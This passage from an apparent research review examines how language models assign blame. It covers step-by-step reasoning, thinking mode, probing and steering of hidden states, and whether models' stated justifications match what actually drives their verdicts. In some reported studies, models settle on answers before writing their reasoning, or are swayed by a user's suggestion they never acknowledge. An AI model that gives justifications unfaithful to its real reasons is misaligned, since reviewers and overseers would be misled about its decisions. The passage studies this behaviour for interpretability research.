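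The training examples described the original model's verdicts, but training changed some of those verdicts, so an explanation could be right about the old model and wrong about the new one. Guo and colleagues added a penalty for changing verdicts, which reduced the drift without stopping it. Where the two models called for different explanations, the new model's explanation matched its own behaviour 82% of the time with the penalty. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old model better. In a version of the experiment with exam questions, the researchers added other training that makes models more sycophantic, and the explanations changed to match the new behaviour without any new examples, which could not have happened if the model were repeating a stored fact that never changed.

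Another option is to keep the original model fixed and train a copy to explain its answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, where they trained the copy to predict how the original's answer would change if they removed part of the question. Any improvement can then only come from better reports.

Training that changes the decision can be good. If a model's justifications never give gender as a reason, and training stops gender from affecting its ratings, the justifications become more faithful and the ratings fairer. But the new model's reports are not evidence about the old model's ratings. A safety manager reviewing last year's accident reports would need an explanation of the model that rated them.

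### What a blame version would need

An experiment on blame could replace the shoppers with invented judges. One judge might give great weight to capacity, ignore the severity of the injury and, against common sense, blame people less when they had a duty. The model would learn from pairs of workshop stories which supervisor each judge blames more, then report that judge's weights in a new conversation. Before asking for the report, researchers would have to check that the model had learned the odd weights, because its earlier moral training might prevent it from doing so.

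A model that can accurately report an invented judge's weights might still be unable to report its own. Researchers would also have to estimate the weights behind its ordinary blame ratings and compare its reports with guesses by another model that has read the same stories. If they then trained it to report better, they would have to estimate the weights again afterwards.

In the invented workshop figures, the supervisor's duty matters far more when the harm is unintentional than when it is intentional, so a model that reported a single average weight for duty would be badly wrong about both kinds of story. Researchers should therefore ask for separate weights for each kind and include an interaction term for duty and intention in the regression.

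The stories also have to be difficult enough for verdicts to vary. Guo and colleagues warn that if removing a cue almost never changes the answer, a model can learn to say "no change" every time and still score well. A model would therefore learn little from stories in which nearly everyone blames the supervisor.

Finally, researchers should collect an ordinary justification along with the reported weights. Plunkett and colleagues measured what models can report when asked, which may be more than their justifications include. A model might accurately report that the injury's severity carries a third as much weight as the supervisor's duty, yet never mention severity when it explains why she is to blame.

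## How step-by-step reasoning changes blame judgments

Language models sometimes rate blame differently when they reason first. Researchers usually consider the change an improvement if it brings the model's judgments closer to people's, but a model can resemble people in one respect and differ greatly in another.

Step-by-step reasoning may make a model's blame judgments more human-like in one sense but not in others, because "human-like" can refer to the average rating, the spread of ratings or the weight given to each factor. Suppose 100 people rate the workshop supervisor's blame from 0 to 100, and half of them say 80 while the other half say 20. A model that always answers 50 matches their average, though none of them gave that rating. A model that answers 80 half the time and 20 the other half also matches the spread. If the researcher then removes the supervisor's duty to inspect,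 and people's average falls to 15 while both models answer as before, neither model gives the duty the weight that people give it.

### Four prompts for the same questions

The most direct evidence on blame comes from Yu and colleagues, who gave their 32 models every question with four prompts. In one prompt, they told the model to answer without reasoning, and in another to analyze the case step by step. In a self-reflection prompt, they asked for an initial answer with a brief reason, then a check for missed facts, then a final answer. In the last, they told the model to analyze intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, capacity and obligation before judging. The table averages the results over all models and over responsibility and blame.

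| Prompt | Exact matches with experts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 40.45% | 0.373 |
| Step by step | 43.13% | 0.397 |
| Self-reflection | 40.33% | 0.337 |
| Five named factors | 41.93% | 0.387 |

Step-by-step reasoning brought the models slightly closer to the experts and had the best average for both blame and responsibility. Self-reflection hardly changed the share of exact matches and made the models worse at ranking a story's characters.

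Some of the gain from step-by-step reasoning has little to do with better judgment. Gemma3-1B, one of the smallest models, went from 16.07% to 39.07% on responsibility, which accounts for about an eighth of the average improvement. But its rank correlation only rose from 0.072 to 0.107, so its answers still gave almost no indication of which character was more responsible. It probably just switched to a more common label. However, the comparison may understate what reasoning does for larger models. Developers trained several of them, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-nano, to reason before answering, and these may have done so even when prompted not to.

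The averages also hide large differences between models. These are the exact matches on blame for five of them:

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Self-reflection | Five named factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 51.14% | 55.80% | 49.68% | 58.45% |
| GLM4-9B | 32.33% | 42.53% | 32.86% | 38.58% |
| Step-3.7-flash | 55.81% | 60.60% | 58.45% | 56.00% |
| Grok-4.3 | 60.31% | 60.60% | 60.25% | 58.96% |
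| GPT-5-nano | 49.84% | 46.85% | 45.84% | 44.12% |

When the prompt required the models to discuss the five factors, Kimi-K2.5's score on blame rose by 7.3 points and GPT-5-nano's fell by 5.7. With more than 3,700 questions about blame, neither change is likely to be due to chance. GPT-5-nano's score on responsibility did not change (53.04% with both prompts).

Step-by-step reasoning seems to have changed how severely GPT-5-nano judged people more than whom it blamed most, since its rank correlation for blame barely moved (from 0.532 to 0.518). With the five-factor prompt, Grok-4.3 had its highest rank correlation (0.718) but its lowest share of exact matches, meaning it got better at ordering the characters by blame but worse at choosing the level of blame for each.

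Making a model discuss the right factors therefore doesn't ensure a more human verdict. The prompt names the factors but doesn't define them, say whether each is present or explain how to combine them. A model might write that the supervisor did not intend the injury and treat that as an excuse, whereas in the Path Model it only means that her duty and capacity matter. Or it might count how many of the five factors are present, as if they all mattered equally in every case. These are guesses, but reading GPT-5-nano's answers could test them. A separate paragraph on each factor doesn't show a safety manager that the rating is sound.

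### Thinking mode on and off

Thinking mode allows a cleaner comparison than prompts because researchers can switch it on and off in the same model. Madur (2026) did this with five models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, using 100 scenarios that included trolley problems, acts of disloyalty and policy questions such as predictive policing. The models gave yes-or-no moral verdicts, such as whether an act was permissible, but did not rate blame. They also chose which of six ethical frameworks, such as deontological or utilitarian (judging acts by their results), best described their answer. Each model answered three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority answers.

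| Model | Verdict changed | Framework changed | Average reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that models read and write. Claude's 33 tokens amount to a sentence or two, so its verdicts may have been stable only because it hardly reasoned. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found similarly little reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which produced none in 96.5% of its answers on a low-effort setting and typically used seven tokens when given a budget of 8,000. Researchers who report only that they switched thinking on may therefore be describing answers produced with almost no reasoning.

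However, the amount of reasoning doesn't fully explain how often a model changes its verdict. Gemini wrote far more than GPT-5.5 but changed its verdict less often. That may be because Gemini's "off" setting still allowed a little thinking.

Madur had no human verdicts for these scenarios, so could not tell whether the changes moved toward people's views or away from them, but could measure whether the models came to agree with each other. Overall they did not, since agreement was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the 21 scenarios that had divided the models, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10, while in four of the 79 unanimous scenarios one model broke away. We would expect some of this even if the models had just answered again, because scenarios chosen for disagreement tend to show less of it the second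 time, and any change in unanimous ones must be toward more disagreement. Madur also treats the gain as suggestive, since it would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons in the study.

Thinking may have made some models' verdicts more consistent when people's backgrounds varied. Ten scenarios came in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's nationality, age or criminal record. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts in three scenarios without thinking and in one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen went from two to one, and Claude and Gemini stayed at one. A difference of one or two scenarios is very weak evidence, but a larger test would be worthwhile. If thinking reduces the influence of nationality on verdicts, that is an improvement whether or not humans are equally consistent.

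### New reasons for the same verdict

All five models changed the framework they named more often than they changed their verdict. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the decision. Part of the gap, though, comes from the test's design, which offered six frameworks but only two verdicts. Frameworks also varied more than verdicts within a single mode. A model's three answers differed in framework in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and in verdict in at most 7.

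Even if a model really changes its moral framework after reasoning, both of its accounts can be true. A person who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one can justify this by the number of lives saved or by a principle that permits harm as a side effect. Both support the same verdict, and a model might cite one in a quick answer and the other after reasoning.

Readers can't rely on the blame label to predict the model's next verdict. Suppose a model gives a supervisor "high" blame both with and without step-by-step reasoning. It cites the severity of the injury when it answers directly, and her duty to inspect when it reasons first. Severity may have driven the first rating and duty the second, or the same factor may have driven both and the reasoning only produced a more respectable explanation. Distinguishing these possibilities would require varying both facts, with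 and without reasoning.

Madur's form put the verdict before the framework, so without thinking, the framework was a post-hoc explanation. With thinking, the model could reason before it wrote either.

Madur also checked whether the framework each model named fitted its reasoning, by counting words typical of each framework. The named framework matched the reasoning at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. Claude's figure rests on only 25 answers, because its short reasoning rarely used such words. Even a match would show only that the model's two descriptions were consistent, and both could be wrong about what drove the verdict.

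### Closer on responsibility, further away on the decision

In the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, the models' average ratings of responsibility were closer to people's with thinking mode on. For the kidney failure, people's average rating was 3.94 out of 5, while models averaged 3.91 with thinking mode and 3.66 without it. For missing out on the transplant, people averaged 3.56 and models without thinking mode averaged 3.23, while models with it came close to people's rating. Five of the 12 models ran in only one mode, so some of the difference may come from differences between the models rather than from thinking mode.

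Thinking mode moved models' ratings of responsibility closer to people's, but it moved their decisions about who gets the kidney further away, because it made models even less likely to favour the patient without the harmful habit. Whether thinking appears to make models more human-like therefore depends on which of the two is tested.

Reasoning may also move models' judgments away from people's on the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a person off a bridge would stop a trolley and save five others. Most people think pushing the person is wrong. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. They asked whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian in general.

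Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test with four OpenAI models and several wordings in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* When the prompt described the footbridge case in full, GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the person, but the reasoning models o3 and o3-mini did so in 43% and 71% of their answers, respectively. The wording could matter just as much. GPT-4o-mini, which like GPT-4o does not reason before answering, said in at least 93% of its answers that the user should not push the person, but when asked whether pushing is "morally permissible", it said yes 92% of the time.

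In the version where the user pulls a lever to divert the trolley, the apparent effect of reasoning disappeared when Himmelreich described the case in full. GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in only 14% of its answers to the original prompt, mostly because it refused to answer or gave no clear answer. With the full description, it endorsed pulling the lever every time, as o3-mini did. Nine days earlier, the same version of GPT-4o had endorsed pulling the lever in 30% of its answers to the original prompt.

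The models compared may also differ in much more than whether they reason. The footbridge results fit the idea that reasoning makes models more utilitarian than people, but they can't establish it.

### When people disagree

Models match people's judgments less well in cases that divide people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' and people's judgments of detailed real-life dilemmas. The models agreed with people where people agreed with each other, but did not capture the range of views where people were divided. They also drew on a narrower set of values. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models tended to give a single recommendation in cases where people were split.

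Neither result isolates the effect of reasoning. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) isolated it in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, but for judgments about hate speech, emotions and chatbot helpfulness. They asked models to predict what share of people would choose a given label. If 60% of people call a post hateful and the model predicts 90%, its error is 0.30.

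The study tested ordinary models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and compared them with related models that had extra training in reasoning on problems with checkable answers. On items where at least a third of people disagreed with the majority, step-by-step reasoning made the ordinary models' predictions more accurate in 70% of comparisons. But the models with extra training beat the ordinary ones in only 18%. Making them reason for longer rarely helped.

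When the prompt contained no worked examples, the reasoning-trained models had a lower average error on these divided items in four of the five datasets than ordinary models answering directly. For chatbot helpfulness, the average error was 0.272 for ordinary models answering directly, 0.240 for reasoning-trained models and 0.202 for ordinary models reasoning step by step. When the prompt did contain examples, the reasoning-trained models did worse in four of the five datasets than ordinary models answering directly.

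Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning-trained model's responses focused on the labelling guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's responses took account of people's different backgrounds. They suspect that training on mathematics and code, where each problem has one right answer, encourages this. If the same happens with blame, a model asked how 100 employees would judge the supervisor might derive a verdict from the company's rules and predict that nearly all of them would share it.

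Predicting other people's opinions is a different task from giving one's own, so these results may not apply to ordinary blame ratings. Yu and colleagues' benchmark can't show whether they do, because it includes only the questions on which their two experts agreed. A test of the spread of opinion would need many people's ratings of each story, including stories on which people disagree.

### The weight of each factor

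The limited evidence suggests that reasoning has little effect on how much weight models give different factors. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied the context of moral scenarios and measured how much the models' choices changed. Turning reasoning on in GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B changed the paper's measure of context sensitivity by at most 1.5 percentage points and the likelihood of choosing an action by at most 2.5 points on average. The paper made this comparison in only two models, and averages can hide changes in opposite directions. It also studied choices of action rather than judgments of blame.

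Reasoning may do more to remove influences that nobody would defend. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* measured how much models favoured particular answer words regardless of their meaning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this preference fell from 0.38 to almost zero when the model reasoned at length. Other distortions caused by the format also shrank, by varying amounts. An influence like this would never appear in a justification, so removing it makes the justification more faithful even if the wording stays the same.

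A researcher could collect a model's blame ratings on the same factorial vignette with thinking on and off, and compare the effect of the supervisor's duty in each mode with its effect on people's ratings. If the duty moves people's ratings by 35 points, and the model's by 10 without thinking and 30 with it, then reasoning has made the duty's effect on the model more like its effect on people, which is the similarity that matters most for justifications.

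### Anger, thinking and blame

Anger about one thing can make people assign more blame for another. Lerner and colleagues found in 1998 that participants they had angered blamed others more and wanted harsher punishments in unrelated legal cases. The effect was weaker among participants who had been told they would have to account for their judgments.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether something similar happens in language models. Their stories describe negligence and wrongdoing. In one, a salesman sells a used car that he knows has a hidden defect, and the buyer later pays $1,000 to repair it. The model rated on a five-point scale how much it agreed that the person should be blamed and, in a separate question, that the punishment should be severe. The researchers induced anger either by telling the model in the prompt to take on the emotion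 or by adding a pattern associated with anger to the model's internal activity while it wrote its answer.

When the researchers altered the models' internal activity with thinking on, anger tended to increase both blame and punishment, as it does in people. With thinking off, the effect was weaker, absent or reversed in some models. The results varied a lot between models. The comparison is also cleaner for the Qwen3 models, in which the researchers could switch thinking on and off, than for Olmo 3, for which they compared two separately trained versions that may differ in other ways.

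Step-by-step reasoning thus made these models more human-like by making them more susceptible to a human bias. A judge's anger about something else doesn't make the salesman more blameworthy, and people seem to correct for such anger when they expect to explain their judgment. The effect might be useful to a researcher simulating a jury, but a safety manager reviewing accident reports would be better off with a model that anger didn't affect, even if its ratings matched people's less well.

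However, thinking doesn't always make models more like people. In the same study, it made their choices about money more rational than people's typically are. People usually reject a 50-50 bet unless they could win considerably more than they could lose, but Qwen3-4B with thinking on showed little sign of this caution. Reasoning can therefore remove one human bias while strengthening another, and an overall score for resemblance to people would combine the two effects.

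The way the researchers induced an emotion also affected what a reader could learn from the reasoning. When the prompt told the model to feel something, the model typically reasoned in a neutral tone and used the emotion as an explicit premise, so a reader could see its influence and discount it. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity instead, the reasoning itself became emotional in tone. If that happened in the case of the salesman, a reader might see only a harsh account of his dishonesty, with no sign that the harshness came from the induced emotion.

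## What models' internal states show about blame

Nobody can find an influence like artificially added anger by checking which reasons a justification names, so some researchers look inside the model instead.

After each layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a formula that predicts one fact from those numbers, such as whether the supervisor in a story had a duty to inspect. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers find the weights using stories where they already know the answer, then test the probe on new stories. If its predictions are accurate there, the hidden state contains the information, but the model may not be using it. To test whether the information can affect the verdict, researchers change the hidden state in the direction that raises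 the probe's probability and let the model continue. If the verdict then goes from "low" to "high" blame, changing the hidden state in that direction can raise blame.

### Five factors in five small models

Yu and colleagues did both with judgments of responsibility and blame. They used five models from the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than leading commercial models have. Each model reasoned step by step about the benchmark's stories, and the researchers applied the probes to the hidden state from which it produced the verdict word. For the template stories, they trained each probe on seven of the eight kinds of event and tested it on the eighth, so it couldn't succeed just by memorizing a setting.

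A probe's weights also give a direction in which to push the hidden state. But people who act intentionally in these stories may also tend to have foreknowledge, so a push toward "intentional" might raise both. The researchers therefore removed from each direction the part it shared with the other four probes. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with weights of 3 and 4 in the intention probe and 1 and 0 in the obligation probe. Removing the shared part leaves 0 and 4, so a push along the new direction changes only the second number and leaves the obligation probe's answer alone. The push itself is

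h′ = h ± 8v

where h is the hidden state, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and the sign determines whether the push strengthens or weakens the factor.

They compared each pushed verdict with three others: the model's original verdict, its verdict after an equally large push in a random direction, and its verdict after a push along a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. The verdict had to rise when they strengthened the factor and fall when they weakened it. If the original verdict was already "no" or "high", it could move only one way, so they tested only that change. A setting passed if significantly more than half of its questions met this standard in all three comparisons.

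| Factor | How well probes read it | Where pushes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Near 90% in the three larger models | All five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers |
| Obligation | Near 90% in the three larger models | The same |
| Foreknowledge | Less well, especially in the two smallest models | Both judgments in the Llama models, only responsibility in the Qwen models |
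| Voluntariness | Varied between models | All five models, at some middle layers |
| Capacity | Varied between models | Isolated layers, the fewest of any factor |

Guessing would score 50%. Five models, five factors and two judgments make 50 settings at each depth. Of these, 33 passed at 60% depth, 6 at 20% depth and 9 at the last layer.

The test is demanding because a push that leaves the verdict unchanged counts as a failure. But the significance calculation treats questions about the same story as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The models might also take capacity into account despite its few passes, because they might represent it in a way that a single direction doesn't capture.

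### What the probes may be reading

A model writes its reasoning before it gives its verdict, so if the reasoning includes "she had a duty to check", a probe at the verdict may be picking up the duty from that sentence. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the test at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes did slightly better there, averaging 73.8% against 71.1% at the verdict, and four of the five models had higher averages at the earlier point. So the written reasoning can't be the only source of the information. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where voluntariness, foreknowledge and capacity became easier to read after the model had reasoned, perhaps because the reasoning made explicit something that the story had only implied.

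Pushes at the last prompt token had much less consistent effects. They passed in several models, mainly the Llama ones, but only for some factors and layers. A push that early has to last through all the reasoning that follows, and it may weaken or change along the way.

The information could also come from the wording of the story. A simple classifier given only short letter sequences from each story did worse than the probes at most layers of the three larger models. The probes' advantage was less consistent in the two smallest models.

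Obligation poses a more serious problem because the characters' roles determine it in every template, as in the workshop example. A supervisor or parent always has a duty to prevent the harm, so a probe that detects people in charge would look like a probe that detects duties. The stories from Reddit have separate human labels for obligation, but people in charge probably have duties in most of those too. Researchers could test the existing probe on stories in which inspections are the safety officer's job. If it still detects a duty for the supervisor, it is responding to her job title.

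In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues tested how early they could detect the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B as the models reasoned about exam questions. They used probes to read the answer from hidden states, and they also stopped the models partway and made them answer. Both methods often revealed the final answer well before a second model could find it in the written reasoning. The mismatch was much larger on easier, general-knowledge questions than on harder, graduate-level science questions. On a measure where 0 means that the text and the hidden states become more informative at the same pace, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227.

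Nobody has shown that the same happens with blame. If it does, a model judging a supervisor who sabotaged a guard might settle on "high" before writing any reasons. Those reasons could still be faithful, since an early verdict can depend on her intention as much as a later one can. But they couldn't be a record of how the model reached the verdict.

### What a successful push leaves open

Pushing a model's hidden state along a direction can change its verdict without showing that the direction drives its ordinary verdicts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the five models, pushes along the intention and obligation directions could change verdicts, and both directions passed the tests just as the larger models' did. But with the step-by-step prompt used in the probing, its blame ratings had almost no rank correlation with the experts' (0.011), and its ordinary verdicts showed hardly any sign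 of depending on intention and obligation as people's do. A push may also change the hidden state far more than changing a fact in the story would.

Even when a direction affects ordinary verdicts, its label may be wrong. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined this in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and measured how strongly each model preferred the better version. Other pairs involved manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose checked which standard each pair involved.

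The researchers then copied the output of individual attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier words) from one version of a phrase to the other. They had already identified ten heads in each model that shifted moral answers. These heads accounted for as large a share of the effect on the other norms as on moral answers when the prompt contained the word "morally", and a slightly larger share when it didn't. Removing them reduced the models' preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter, whether the pair was moral or not. A single direction in the hidden states also shifted judgments of every kind, including whether a thing was good or bad.

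A direction labelled "obligation" might similarly include some general disapproval of the person. Yu and colleagues' method reduces this risk because it removes what all five probes have in common, including any shared disapproval. But comparing the obligation direction with a random direction, or with one from shuffled labels, would not reveal any disapproval that remained. A better comparison would be to push along a direction for rudeness. If that raised blame as much as the obligation direction did, the effect would have little to do with obligation.

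Under the Path Model, a duty should matter mostly when the harm was unintentional. Another test is therefore whether pushing a model's internal state along the obligation direction raises its blame of a careless supervisor more than its blame of a saboteur. Equal increases would suggest that the direction raises blame in general.

Liga and colleagues also found information that was easy to read from the models but had little influence. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, the models favoured the same standard as the human raters 81% to 92% of the time. But when the researchers removed or exchanged the direction that carried this information, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. A model can thus represent a case as being about morality, or perhaps duty, without its verdict depending much on that.

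### Intention and harm after fine-tuning

The side-effect effect, in which people call a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one, also appears in language models. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compared three models before and after the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models rated intentionality from 0 to 10 in 80 short stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one, but were not asked about blame. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies and not caring.

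To locate the effect, the researchers also ran a story through the original model, copied its hidden states at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let that model finish. The table gives the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Smallest gap after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
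| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

In an earlier study of 22 people who read 20 of the stories, the gap was 3.15. A larger Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters, had a gap of 0.39 before fine-tuning and 6.07 after, nearly twice the human gap.

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings out the bias and that the bias is located in a few middle-to-late layers. The first conclusion is plausible, but the original models may have been bad at the task. Their average ratings for both kinds of story were between 3.5 and 5.6, which a model could produce without judging intention. Checking whether they rated deliberate acts above accidents would help settle this.

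The swaps don't fully support the second conclusion. Copying the hidden states at layer 15 discards everything that fine-tuning changed in the first 15 layers, so the source could be any of those layers or all of them together. Comparing swaps at successive layers can narrow down the source, but the zeros in the table alone can't. The swaps also undid more than the side-effect effect. Average scores on four general tests fell by only 0.2 to 1.5 points, but Mistral's score on a test of truthfulness fell by almost 10.

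For justifications of blame, the effect itself matters more than its location. A fine-tuned model that writes "she let it happen intentionally" may have concluded this partly because the injury was severe, in which case the intention it cites is not independent of the harm. The intention probes that Yu and colleagues trained could help show where the harm has its influence. If a probe detects more intention in the harmful version of a story than in the helpful one, the harm has already affected the model's internal estimate. If it detects no difference, the gap in ratings must arise later, when the model turns that estimate into a rating. The probe would first need retraining, though, because its labels concern whether an act was deliberate, not whether the outcome was intentional.

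### Ethical frameworks during reasoning

A probe can also follow a model's reasoning from step to step. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to reason about everyday moral cases in four steps. The models judged, for example, which of two actions was better or whether an excuse was reasonable, but not how much blame anyone deserved. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, according to how much the step relied on duties, consequences, character or one of two kinds of agreement between people.

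The leading framework changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and only about one response in six kept the same one throughout. Some of this switching may be an artefact of the scoring. The leading framework at a step typically got only about 35 points, so a small change in the scores could change which framework led.

In the two open models, probes could partly read this mix of frameworks from the hidden states, with an error 17% to 22% lower than that of a guess based only on the step number. But the probes read each hidden state at the end of a step the model had just written, and the scores they had to predict came from that same text. Finding an appeal to duty after the model has written about duty doesn't show that duty shaped the judgment. Yu and colleagues addressed this problem by going back to the end of the prompt, but it remains unresolved here.

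Huang and colleagues also tried to change the reasoning by adding a direction associated with keeping to one framework. They compared the accuracy of responses that kept to one framework with that of responses that switched. In Qwen, adding the direction increased the single-framework responses' lead from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points. In Llama, those responses went from 1.3 points more accurate than the others to 0.2 points less accurate. Only the models with the added direction were compressed, so compression may account for some of these small changes.

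Frameworks were easiest to read with a probe at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen, but the researchers estimated that a push would reduce switching most at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen. They made this estimate from stored hidden states without running the models further, so it can't identify the best layer for a push. It does suggest that the layer where a probe works best is a poor guide to where a push would have the most effect.

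### A suggestion that the author is in the wrong

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), Im, Oldfield and colleagues start from a change to the prompt instead of a label. They gave two models posts in which people describe their own conflicts and asked whether the post's author was in the wrong. Half the prompts included the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

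With that sentence, agreement with the community's verdicts fell from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters. A search of 500 responses from each model found that Gemma acknowledged the suggestion in at least 4 and DeepSeek in 113. A response can omit the suggestion and still be faithful if the suggestion didn't change the answer, so these counts don't give rates of unfaithfulness. But Gemma's drop of 3.6 points means the suggestion changed at least about 18 answers in every 500, and the search probably didn't miss enough acknowledgements to account for all of them.

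Two responses to the same prompt can differ for many reasons, which makes it hard to see what the suggestion did to the reasoning. Im and colleagues therefore fed the model the same response twice, once after the prompt with the suggestion and once after the prompt without it, and compared the probabilities it gave to each possible next word. Because the response up to that word was the same both times, any difference had to come from the suggestion.

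To locate the suggestion's influence inside the model, they trained a small add-on network to imitate it by editing hidden states halfway through the layers. The network's most important edits were often at the words of the question and at line breaks, indentation and punctuation. They then tested those places in the original model by copying in the hidden states from the other version of the prompt. This reversed 16.2% of the shift in word probabilities in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, about two to eight times as much as copying hidden states at the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

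More than 80% of the suggestion's influence therefore went through other places or needed them as well. The question's importance is expected, because it comes right after the suggestion in the prompt. The line breaks and punctuation are more interesting, because a reader looking for the reasons behind a verdict would skip them.

The user's suggestion also affected how Gemma worded its reasons. In one case, the author had complained about a delayed flight in front of the attendants. When the researchers simulated removing the suggestion, Gemma became more likely to write about the attendants' poor "behavior" instead of their "service", and to describe the author as treated "unfairly" instead of "dismissed". So the wording of a justification can shift toward the user's opinion even when the events it cites stay the same.

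The study tested only one suggestion, but the method would work just as well with a fact about the case. A researcher could add or remove the supervisor's duty to inspect while keeping the model's justification fixed. If this changed the probability of "high" but not the probability of the sentence citing the duty, the model would probably have cited the duty whether or not the case included it.

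### Using internal readings to predict a change

All these methods require a researcher to suspect a particular factor in advance. Some newer tools describe whatever a hidden state contains, so they might reveal a factor that nobody had suspected. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three such tools on a wide range of chatbot behaviour, but not on blame. One answers questions about a hidden state, one describes it in ordinary language, and one breaks it down into labelled features.

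In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They collected many such edits, only some of which had changed a model's behaviour, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which ones had. It predicted no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The same was true of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

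The tools usually detected both the feature that an edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the ordinary-language descriptions included a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. In the workshop case, such a tool might report "supervisor", "duty to inspect" and "blame" together, leaving the reader to guess which of the first two led to the third.

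Karvonen and colleagues left out tools that alter hidden states, because using them can come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess. Their finding is therefore not evidence against tools that push or swap hidden states.
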